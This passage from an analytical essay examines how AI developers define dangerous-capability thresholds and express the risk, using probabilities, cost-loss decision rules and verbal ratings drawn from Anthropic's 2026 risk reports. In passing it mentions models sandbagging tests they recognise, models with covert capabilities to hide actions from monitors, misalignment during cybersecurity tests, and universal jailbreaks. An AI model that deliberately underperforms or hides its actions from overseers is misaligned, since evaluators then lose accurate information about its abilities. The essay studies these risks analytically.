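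Rewriting also creates a fifth event that people can mistake for a crossing, the developer's announcement of one. Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that if a model technically crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the line or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the line. If he is right, a forecaster could predict announcements very well and still have a poor idea of what the models can do.

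### The clarity test

Decision analysts use the clarity test to check whether an event is defined precisely enough to have a probability. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future, including the result of any experiment anyone might run, but who refuses to interpret words. The definition passes if she could say whether the event happened without asking what any of its words mean.

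Anthropic's CB-1 threshold fails this test. A model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". The clairvoyant would have to ask how many people are in the group, and how much time and money they have. She would also need to know whether to compare the model with a search engine, with the AI of 2023 or with a competitor's current product. She could not say whether a weapon with a one-in-fifty chance of killing thousands has "serious potential".

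The new CB-2 is easier for the clairvoyant to judge because Anthropic added footnotes to clarify its terms. In them, Anthropic specifies that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and that the world-leading specialists whom the model must replace number, for example, in the hundreds. The main remaining problem is the word "could". A team that "could" complete the work with the model's help might succeed 5% or 95% of the time, and Anthropic doesn't specify which it means.

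Anthropic defines a doubled rate of progress in AI research as two years' worth of progress in one year. If developers would normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year from computing power and better algorithms combined, doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain. The company warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not bring twice the progress. The clairvoyant could apply this definition, but the threshold also requires that automation be a "plausible" cause of much of the speed-up. She would already know whether it was the cause, so "plausible" refers to what Anthropic's staff would believe, and they would have to say how probable an explanation must be before they call it plausible.

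A threshold can be unclear even when it includes a number. One criterion used by Magic, a small AI developer, is that a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure by a factor of at least ten. That is fairly clear once someone fixes the starting cost. A less clear criterion is that a student-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

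### How the definition moves the number

Suppose a developer decides to measure help by an uplift factor, the success rate of novices with the model divided by their success rate without it. The developer doesn't know the factor, but a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale best describes its beliefs. This means the developer believes that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve, and that the factor is equally likely to be above or below 1.5 and has about a two-thirds chance of being between 0.9 and 2.5.

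The probability that the factor exceeds a value *t* is 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/1.5)/0.5), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For a doubling, *t* is 2, and ln(2/1.5)/0.5 is about 0.575. About 28% of the curve lies above that point, so the probability of at least a doubling is about 28%.

The table repeats the calculation for other definitions of "significantly help". It also includes a second model, Model B, whose effect the developer knows much more precisely (median 1.89, standard deviation 0.1).

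| Uplift factor that counts as significant | Model A (median 1.5, spread 0.5) | Model B (median 1.89, spread 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.25 | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| More than 2 | 28% | 28% |
| More than 3 | 8% | Under 0.001% |

The developer has the same evidence about Model A in every row. It could honestly publish 64% or 8%, and a reader who didn't know the definition couldn't interpret either figure. A company that wanted to look safe could also choose the definition after seeing the curve.

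Even with a definition, a single probability doesn't show how likely other effect sizes are. Both models have a 28% chance of at least doubling novices' success, but Model A has about a one-in-twelve chance of tripling it and Model B has practically none. A regulator who worried mostly about very large effects would be far more concerned about Model A. The developer could give her the information she needs by publishing the whole curve, or just the three probabilities in the table.

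Anterola and colleagues suggest a rule for biology that uses such a curve. They would act if the 90th percentile of the estimated uplift in an attacker's chance of success exceeded a set figure. If that figure were 2, they would be acting on a 10% chance of a doubling. Model A's 90th percentile is about 2.85, so they would act on it even though it probably doesn't double an attacker's chance of success. They concede that nobody yet has the estimates needed to apply the rule.

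If a developer leaves "significantly" undefined and averages over what people mean by it, the published probability may barely change even when the developer goes from considerable uncertainty about the factor to knowing it exactly. Say a third of experts draw the line at 1.25, a third at 2 and a third at 3. The average probability for Model A is 34%. If a perfect experiment then shows that the factor is exactly 1.6, only the experts who drew the line at 1.25 will think the model has crossed it, so the average will be 33%.

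Real results can fall so close to a threshold that its exact position matters. In Anthropic's uplift trials, which Anterola and colleagues summarise, participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2, but both models would have exceeded a threshold of 1.8. The trials were small and reported without margins of error, and Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 probably means very little.

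The quantities also differ, since a protocol that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* uses "uplift" for another quantity, how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it. A ratio also doesn't show the starting point. Novices' success rate doubles whether it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 or from 20% to 40%, but the second increase is surely much worse.

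### A trial that someone could run in principle

A sceptic might conclude that if "significantly help" has no sharp boundary, a 28% chance that a model significantly helps is as meaningless as a 28% chance that a film is good.

The sceptic is right about the present wording, but assessors can fix it by defining the event through a reference trial, an experiment that someone could run in principle even if nobody ever does. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), written for the European Food Safety Authority, similarly requires a question whose true answer someone could determine, at least in principle. Assessors can then treat even a conclusion in words as the answer to a yes-or-no question and give it a probability.

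For CB-1, the trial might recruit people with biology degrees and no laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, would use the model with its refusals switched off, and the other half would have the internet and the best AI models of 2023. Everyone would get twelve weeks and the same budget to produce a specified harmless virus, and an outside laboratory would check the results. The model would be above the threshold if the first group succeeded at least twice as often as the second. Because the trial is hypothetical, it can have a million participants, so chance would hardly affect the result. The clairvoyant could say at once whether the model is above the threshold, and a developer could state a probability that it is.

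The sceptic's argument also applies to verdicts. If "significantly help" is too vague for a 28% chance that the model crosses the threshold to mean anything, then the verdict that it does not cross is meaningless too. A developer that rejects probabilities for this reason still has to define "significantly help" before it can give a verdict.

The trial leaves out much of what makes a weapon dangerous. Its participants don't have to obtain a pathogen without anyone noticing, turn it into a usable weapon or spread it. Anthropic lists operational constraints, the difficulty of acquiring materials and hands-on laboratory knowledge among the factors it finds hard to quantify. The trial would at least partly capture the laboratory knowledge. Paid volunteers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker, who might spend years on the project. The trial doesn't cover chemical weapons, and a model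 that recognised the test might perform below its ability. The probability of this event could therefore be low even if the model posed a serious danger by another route. Critics could at least point to the step that the trial omits and propose a better trial, which they can't do when the criterion is the word "significantly".

### Probability and confidence in the evidence

Two estimates of 28% can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Models A and B each have a 28% chance of at least doubling novices' success, but the developer knows much less about Model A. Suppose the developer now runs a real trial with about 235 novices in each group, which would measure the uplift factor to within roughly 25% if one novice in ten succeeds without the model. Finding no effect would lower Model A's probability to 0.3%, while finding a factor of 2.5 would raise it to 71%. The same results would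 move Model B's probability only to 6% and 42%, respectively.

Confidence in this sense is how well a probability would hold up against new evidence. It matters to anyone deciding whether to wait for another study. (Some analysts express low confidence by giving a range of probabilities.)

Developers often leave unclear which of the two they mean. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed the risks of Model 2, an internal model that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Anthropic might have meant that its assessment was now more likely to be wrong, or that its best estimate was unchanged but rested on less evidence.

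In the same risk report, Anthropic's arguments pointed to a "very low" risk from models acting against human wishes, but the company rated the risk "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz agreed with that step, and arithmetic supports it. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 0.1% but has a 5% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 4%. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4%, or about 0.3%, three times the original 0.1%. Doubt about the evidence usually raises a very small probability, because it can't fall much further, but could just as well lower a probability of 90%.

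An outsider can also reject the evidence without proposing a different probability. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. The risk could still have been very low. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's finding on CB-2 may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. If Anthropic had put the chance of crossing the threshold at 10%, readers would still have needed to know about those three experts.

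## How costs of error turn a probability into a yes or no

A developer that gives its model a 10% chance of being above a capability threshold still has to decide what to do. Turning that probability into a yes or no requires comparing the harm a wrong yes would do with the harm a wrong no would do. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat a patient for malaria when malaria is not very probable, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy. Leaving malaria untreated is a much worse mistake than prescribing malaria pills to someone who doesn't need them, whereas needless chemotherapy does serious harm itself.

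### The break-even formula

Suppose a precaution costs the developer *C* whether or not the model is above the threshold, and *p* is the probability that it is above. If the model is above the threshold and the developer does nothing, the extra loss averages *L*. The precaution prevents a fraction *e* of that loss. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of *pL*, and taking the precaution has an expected cost of *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution is cheaper when *p* is greater than *C*/(*eL*), the break-even probability. For example, safeguards that cost $4 million and prevent 80% of a $500 million loss are worth their cost when *p* is above 1%.

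*L* is much smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, because a model can be above the threshold without anyone using it to cause one. In the earlier invented example, a model above the threshold added 0.075 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe within a year (5% of the 1.5-point rise in an attempt's chance of success). If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, *L* is $750 million for that year. Using the full $1 trillion as *L* would make the break-even probability more than 1,300 times too low.

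*C* includes lost benefits as well as the developer's own spending, for example when a classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question or a developer withholds a model that would have found flaws in hospital software. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the trade-offs behind any decision about how much risk to accept: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of mitigation, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these.

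The formula is a version of the cost-loss model of weather forecasting, which goes back to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the meteorologist Anders Ångström. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives the rule by considering only the occasions when the forecast gives some fixed probability *q*. Suppose a council must decide whether to grit its roads against ice on such nights. If it always grits, it pays *C* each night. If it never does, it loses *L* on a fraction *q* of the nights, or *qL* per night on average. Gritting is therefore cheaper whenever *q* exceeds *C*/*L*. In an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so it should be taken when the probability is above 10%. Studies that Richardson cites put the ratio at 0.125 for winter road-gritting and 0.03 for raisin drying, so it is often worth paying for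 protection against something that probably won't happen. When protection is only partial, Richardson divides the cost by the part of the loss that the action can prevent, which is *eL* here.

Pauker and Kassirer introduced a similar rule to medicine almost 50 years ago. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues explain in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024) that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the cost of failing to treat a patient who has the disease, divided by the cost of treating one who doesn't. For a developer, needless safeguards waste *C*, and omitting needed ones forgoes a net saving of *eL* − *C*. Putting those costs into the medical formula gives *C*/(*eL*) again.

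How bad each kind of error would be also determines how much evidence a developer needs before it can rule a capability out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. She should allow release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to 100 or lower. If she starts at even odds, she needs a test result that is 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and a safe model to one in 2,000, she would need 9,204 independent prompts with no harmful answers. If harmful answers were ten times rarer from both models, she would need about 92,000 prompts. The largest set of test prompts that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

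### An example with three actions

Developers usually have more than two options. Suppose releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units. Safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent 80% of the loss. Withholding the model costs 11 units and prevents all of it. The table gives the expected cost of each action at three probabilities that the model is above the threshold.

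| Threshold probability | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Withhold | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.2 | 11 | Release without safeguards |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 11 | Release with safeguards |
| 60% | 60 | 13 | 11 | Withhold |

Safeguards are worth using when the probability is above 1/(0.8 × 100), or 1.25%. Withholding costs 10 more than safeguards and prevents 20 more of the loss, so it is worth choosing only above 10/20, or 50%. Calculating its threshold the same way as for safeguards would give 11/100, or 11%, but that compares withholding with doing nothing, when the developer could use safeguards instead.

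A developer could truthfully write that it "cannot rule out" a crossing whether the probability is 10% or 60%. But it should release a model at 10% with safeguards and withhold one at 60%. Withholding both would raise the expected cost for the first model by 8, and releasing both with safeguards would raise it for the second by 2.

The 50% figure depends heavily on how much of the loss the safeguards prevent. If they prevented only half, withholding the model would be better than relying on safeguards whenever the probability that it is above the threshold exceeded 20%. If they prevented 90%, withholding would be no better than safeguards even for a model that was certain to be above the threshold. So if someone discovers a reliable way around the safeguards, the best action can change even though the probability that the model is above the threshold stays the same.

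A developer can also restrict a model to vetted users, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Anterola and colleagues represent such options with a multiplier on the harm from AI. They set it at 1 for public access and lower for restricted access. It can be higher than 1 when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose restricted access in the example costs 5 and prevents 95% of the loss. It is then better than ordinary safeguards when the probability of the dangerous capability is above about 27%. It is also better than withholding the model at every probability, so at 60% the developer should now offer the model to vetted users instead of withholding it.

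### When a yes or no is enough, and when it isn't

A yes-or-no verdict is as useful as a probability when one decision-maker has two possible actions and everyone agrees on how bad each kind of error would be. For example, if the only question is whether to switch on safeguards, and they are worth using whenever the probability of a dangerous capability is above 1.25%, the decision is the same at 3% as at 93%.

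Most verdicts have many readers, though, with different stakes. Richardson measured how much various users would gain from a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. When the users had probabilities and each applied their own break-even point, all of them did better and a much wider range benefited. Some of that gain came from better information, since the probabilities were based on many runs of the weather model instead of one. But the same probabilities were of limited use when Richardson turned them into a yes or no at a single cut-off for everyone.

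The people who issue a warning may also want a different rule from the people who receive it. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) combined one set of rainfall probabilities for the English county of Devon with two invented tables of losses, one for a member of the public and one for a forecaster who finds false alarms embarrassing. The three most severe of eight forecast categories called for a red warning, the highest level, under the public's losses, but none did under the forecaster's. A tool that Britain's Met Office used, which had no explicit losses behind it, gave warnings much like those based on the forecaster's losses, with only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

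An AI developer is in much the same position as the forecaster. It bears a large share of the cost of a needless precaution, while other people would bear most of the cost of a missed danger. (*Frontier AI Auditing* notes a similar difference over thresholds for triggering audits, where some people worry more about needless audits and others about dangerous companies that escape scrutiny.)

If the developer published a probability, a health ministry could compare it with its own break-even point. Suppose the developer has released the model with the safeguards from the example, which leaves a possible loss of 20. The ministry could spend 1 on protective equipment to prevent a quarter of that loss, or 5, so its break-even probability is 1/5, or 20%. It should buy the equipment if the published probability is 60% but not if it is 10%. It could not make this decision from the words "cannot rule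 out" alone.

Verdicts are also hard to combine. Suppose two teams each start with a 20% probability that a model is above the threshold. Each runs an independent test and gets a result three times as likely from a model above the threshold as from one below it. Each team's probability rises to 43%, so both advise against withholding the model. But the two results together multiply the odds by nine, from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4. That is a probability of 69%, so the developer should withhold the model even though both verdicts were against it.

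Readers can miss a trend across successive models for the same reason. If four models have probabilities of 2%, 8%, 20% and 45% of having crossed the capability threshold, the best action in the three-action example is the same for all of them, and the developer may well describe them in the same words. Someone who saw the probabilities would start preparing for a later model that the developer ought to withhold.

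Preparation matters because testers may notice a crossing late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing as a search for the most dangerous ability that evaluators can detect, which gives a lower bound on what an AI system can do. If the tests near a threshold are insensitive, AI systems may move well past it before anyone detects the crossing. A developer that waits for a detection before it says anything will be late too, whereas its probability could begin to rise earlier. (The figures for successive models are comparable only if the threshold keeps the same definition.)

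Finally, a probability helps a developer decide whether to pay for another study. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Pauker and Kassirer added testing as a third option for doctors, which splits the single treatment threshold in two. The doctor rules the disease out if its probability is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and orders the test if it is in between.

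In the three-action example, a developer that knew for certain whether its model was above the threshold would withhold it if it was and release it without safeguards if it wasn't. If the probability that the model is above the threshold were 10%, a perfect study would reduce the expected cost from 3 to 1.1, so it would be worth at most 1.9. At 50%, it would be worth at most 5.5. Real studies are worth less because they are imperfect and take time.

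### What a precautionary activation implies about the costs

When a developer activates safeguards as a precaution, it has presumably judged that the threshold probability is above the break-even probability. Outsiders see the action but not either figure. A developer would activate the safeguards if its threshold probability were 2% and its break-even probability 1%, or if they were 60% and 30%.

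Outsiders rarely know even what the safeguards cost. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described the extra computing only as "moderate" and gave no total cost. It also said it could test and refine the protections before it needed them, a benefit that didn't depend on whether Opus 4 was dangerous. If that benefit was worth almost as much as the safeguards cost, the net cost and the break-even probability were both close to zero, and outsiders can infer almost nothing from Anthropic's decision to activate the safeguards about how dangerous it thought the model was.

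The loss is even harder to work out. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But Stelling and colleagues, who cite this definition, found that the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to a level of risk it would tolerate. A reader therefore knows roughly how bad the harm would be, but not how likely OpenAI thinks it is once a model crosses a threshold.

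Developers also disagree about what to compare the loss with. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), their baselines include human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The choice of baseline alone can determine the answer. The loss might be 100 compared with a world without such models, but only 1 compared with a world in which a rival already sells an equally capable model. In the second case, safeguards that cost 1 and prevent 80% of the loss would avert only 0.8, so they would not be worth using even if the model were certain to be above the threshold.

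Safety margins can also reflect an unstated judgement about the costs of error. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes manufacturers' fixed limits and margins as rough approximations of a rule based on the costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting. Anthropic's 2025 "sufficiently far below" rule was the same kind of margin, and the company did not say how wide it was.

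If a developer published its probability that a model has a dangerous capability, outsiders could infer from its actions how it weighs the two possible errors. Nixon and colleagues do this for doctors. If a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, treatment makes sense only if failing to treat the disease would be at least four times as harmful as treating needlessly. If a developer published a probability of 5% and activated safeguards anyway, that would make sense only if leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be at least 19 times as harmful as activating them needlessly. Critics could then argue about whether that ratio was reasonable.

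Economou and colleagues want the same openness from agencies that issue warnings. They ask whether an agency's rule of thumb is the best rule for any set of losses. If it is, people can examine those losses, and if it isn't, the agency needs some other justification. Kaur similarly asks evaluators to report the cost ratio and the starting odds behind their standard of evidence. (Whether developers should be the ones to set the costs is a separate dispute.)

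### When the costs are uncertain too

One possible objection is that developers know the costs no better than the probability, so the formula just adds more guesswork. This is hard to deny for biological weapons, because Anterola and colleagues could find so few of the necessary estimates. For cybercrime, they had an estimate of worldwide damage of about $500 billion a year, but its 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

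Even large uncertainty about the loss may not affect the decision, though. Suppose the loss in the three-action example could be anything from 20 to 400. The break-even probability for safeguards is then between about 0.3% and 6.25%, and withholding is never the best choice below 12.5%. The developer should therefore release a model with a 10% probability of having the capability with safeguards, wherever the loss falls in that range. For a model at 60%, safeguards are better if the loss is below about 83, and withholding is better above that. The developer needs a better estimate of the loss only for the second model, and it couldn't know this without the probabilities.

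People can also compare costs that they can't measure. Nixon and colleagues discuss a healthy woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and whose chance of developing symptoms is about 6%. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. After considering illness, public health and money, the authors conclude that none of them justifies treatment and recommend waiting. A safety board that sees a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability could similarly ask whether wrongly releasing it would be at least nine times as bad as needlessly holding it back. A board that gives only a yes-or-no verdict has to make the same comparison, perhaps without noticing.

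The objection is much stronger for expensive precautions than for cheap ones, because an error in the estimated loss is more likely to change the decision. Koessler and colleagues recommend that limits on acceptable risk inform companies' decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Experience in medicine also suggests that people may not use the formula. According to *The threshold model revisited*, the threshold model is not widely used at the bedside, and doctors often act at probabilities above or below those it recommends.

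### Catastrophic losses and worst-case rules

Anyone who minimises expected cost must treat a 1% chance of losing 10,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 100. Many people would reject that if the larger loss were one that a country could never recover from. A council can make up for one bad night over many winters, but if an error ended civilisation, there would be no later decisions to offset the loss.

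Minimising average losses and avoiding very large ones can require different warning rules. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, analyses 30-day periods in which a hazard occurs once on average and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The forecaster should accept false alarms on about 8% of the days without the hazard to minimise the average loss, but on 23% of them to limit the loss in the worst periods. The gap widens as the hazard becomes rarer.

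A very large loss can also make the probability irrelevant. If the loss in the three-action example were 10 million instead of 100, safeguards would be justified at probabilities above one in 8 million, and withholding the model at probabilities above one in 200,000. No current evaluation could establish a probability that low, so the developer would have to withhold every model, whatever the tests showed.

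Some people therefore prefer rules that don't use expected costs. Under the maximin rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, a decision-maker chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, the worst outcome costs 100 without safeguards, 21 with them, and 11 if the developer withholds the model. The developer would withhold the model even if the threshold probability were one in a million.

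The result of the maximin rule also depends on which outcomes people think to include. If withholding the model might leave hospitals without a defence against a cyberattack that costs 200, withholding has the worst possible outcome, so under this rule the developer should release the model with safeguards.

Precautionary rules are usually milder. A typical one requires a developer to protect against any serious danger it can't rule out. This is reasonable for safeguards that impose little burden, and is roughly how Anthropic dealt with Opus 4. But the rule still depends on a probability cut-off *r*, often unwritten, below which the developer considers a danger ruled out.

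Decision-makers who especially want to avoid a catastrophe can keep the formula and give the loss more weight. Richardson shows that the cost-loss rule still works if users replace money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to them, and that risk-averse users will then act at lower probabilities. If a board counts the loss of 100 as though it were 300, safeguards are worthwhile above a probability of about 0.4% instead of 1.25%, and withholding the model is worthwhile above about 17% instead of 50%. The board would still release a model with safeguards at 10%, but it would withhold one at 30% that a less cautious board would release.

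## Verbal ratings such as "unlikely" and "very low" compared with numbers

A developer can use a verbal rating, which gives a likelihood or risk level in words, to express more than a yes or no without publishing a probability. Anthropic rates the main dangers from its models this way. A verbal rating has degrees, so it can rise gradually as a danger grows. But a board or a health ministry can't compare "very low" with its break-even probability until someone explains what the phrase means.

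### Anthropic's ratings in February and August 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated four threats, and the August edition merged the two weapons threats into one. The August ratings for automated research and weapons in the table come from Mowshowitz's summary.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models acting against human wishes in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February, "misalignment" in August) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
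| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible (all such weapons) |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible (all such weapons) |

These words describe the risk of a catastrophe once safeguards are in place, which is very different from a threshold probability. In February, Anthropic had "high uncertainty" about whether its best-protected models had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It still rated the risk very low, because it trusted the safeguards. The two can also come apart for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's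 July models was low, but think it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. ("Plausible" has no stated range either.)

In February, Anthropic gave no numerical ranges for the words in its summary table, or in its explanations of the ratings for sabotage and known weapons. Writing about the August edition, Mowshowitz complains that nobody has a strict definition of "very low", "low" and "medium", so the conclusion is bound to be "kind of vibey". He would call the misalignment risk medium, whereas Anthropic calls it low. They may disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or they may be using different words for the same probability.

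Anthropic uses these ratings loosely. Its February summary calls the risk "low" for all four threats, including the three it rates "very low", so "low" sometimes includes "very low" and sometimes means the next level up. For sabotage and known weapons, Anthropic also gives the same rating to two different quantities: the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. With five such developers, the total would be roughly five times what one of them adds.

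A broad rating can also hide a change in risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The February edition dropped "fully", perhaps only for style. Two months later, in an update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic deserves credit for adding the comparison, because the rating alone would have suggested that nothing had changed. But readers still don't know how much higher the risk was. If "very low" means anything below 1%, a risk could rise 90-fold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, without a change in rating.

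The size of a correction is just as hard to judge. In August, Anthropic revised its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the February assessment had overlooked the contractor chats that ran without bioweapon filters. Readers can't tell from the two labels whether Anthropic had underestimated the risk by a factor of two or fifty.

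Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere in the February edition, and one of them is easier to check than the verbal ratings. Anthropic quotes its earlier prediction about universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any question in a dangerous field. It had expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none in more than six months, so readers could compare the prediction with what happened. Anthropic then concluded that such jailbreaks are "rare", which is much harder to check.

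### The wording of the August argument

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that the change was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. There was no published boundary between the two levels, so some of them may have agreed about the risk and disagreed only about what to call it.

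Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating with a more systematic argument, built from eight claims. The report distinguishes known misalignment from two unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, times the harm expected if it does, times the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents.

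That formula multiplies numbers, but Anthropic fills it in with words. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Expected harm is "low" for both known and context-dependent misalignment, and catastrophic harm from either is "likely to be mitigated". There is no rule for multiplying "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely". Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would measure its terms.

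Verbal ratings are also hard to add up. Anthropic's eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall rating must then be at least "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so he can't see how the arguments could support "very low". Anthropic might reply that "low" here includes "very low", as it did in the February summary, or that "very low" referred only to misalignment that arises naturally. If the ratings had been numbers, readers could have checked whether the parts fit the total.

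The third claim, that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", rests on four weaker sub-claims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, so this is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds, and each "unlikely" sub-claim alone would lower the probability to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 1.8%.

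But the four pieces of evidence are not fully independent. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to hide what they are doing from the people and programs that check them. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose that the four pieces of evidence would then be worthless and the assessor would be back at the starting probability of 50%. The overall probability of pervasive misalignment is about 4% if "unlikely" means 5%, but about 14%, more than three times as high, if it means 25%. The 50% starting probability is only for illustration and is probably much too high.

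### Three "unlikely" steps in a row

Verbal ratings work worst when an outcome requires several events in succession. In February, Anthropic reasoned that a catastrophe from a novel weapon would require "several individually unlikely events". Someone with ample resources would have to try to design the weapon and succeed, and someone would have to release it, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic thought each step plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely".

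If "unlikely" means 25%, a chain of three unlikely steps has a probability of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%. If it means 5%, the probability is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.01%. Both are reasonable readings of the word. They differ by a factor of five at each step, and so by a factor of 125 over three steps and 3,125 over five.

A difference that large can change a decision. In the earlier example with three actions, safeguards were worth using when the probability that the model was above the threshold exceeded 1.25%. Suppose a model would be above the threshold only if three things, each rated "unlikely," were all true. A board that read "unlikely" as 25% would use the safeguards, and one that read it as 5% would not.

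The multiplication also works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Mowshowitz makes this objection when he argues that states would be much more likely to attempt such a weapon if they expected to succeed. In an extreme case, three events that each have a 25% chance always happen together, so the chance of all three is also 25%. Readers can't tell from the phrase "individually unlikely" whether the author has allowed for this.

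In August, Anthropic put numbers on the same chain. Mowshowitz reports that it gave each potential attacker a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and a finished weapon a 5–20% chance of being used within a decade. For one attacker, these multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The overall range Mowshowitz gives, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends, which would fit about ten potential attackers.

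The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the figures are imprecise. They were still much more useful than "highly unlikely", because a critic could dispute them one at a time. Mowshowitz thinks the estimate for the chance of an attempt looks low given the historical record, and that the estimate for the chance of use is far too low, especially for accidents. He also asks how many attackers Anthropic had in mind.

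The figures also show that a highly unlikely event can be a very large risk, whereas a reader of the February edition could easily have taken "highly unlikely" as a reason to stop worrying. Anthropic estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thinks the worst novel weapons could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At 0.2% a year, the top of its range, the expected damage would therefore be at least twice that of the COVID-19 example.

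### How people read likelihood words

The best-known experiments on this problem concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns a probability range to each of its likelihood terms. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "very likely" at least 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities they conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the panel's table of ranges, and others saw numbers beside the words in each sentence.

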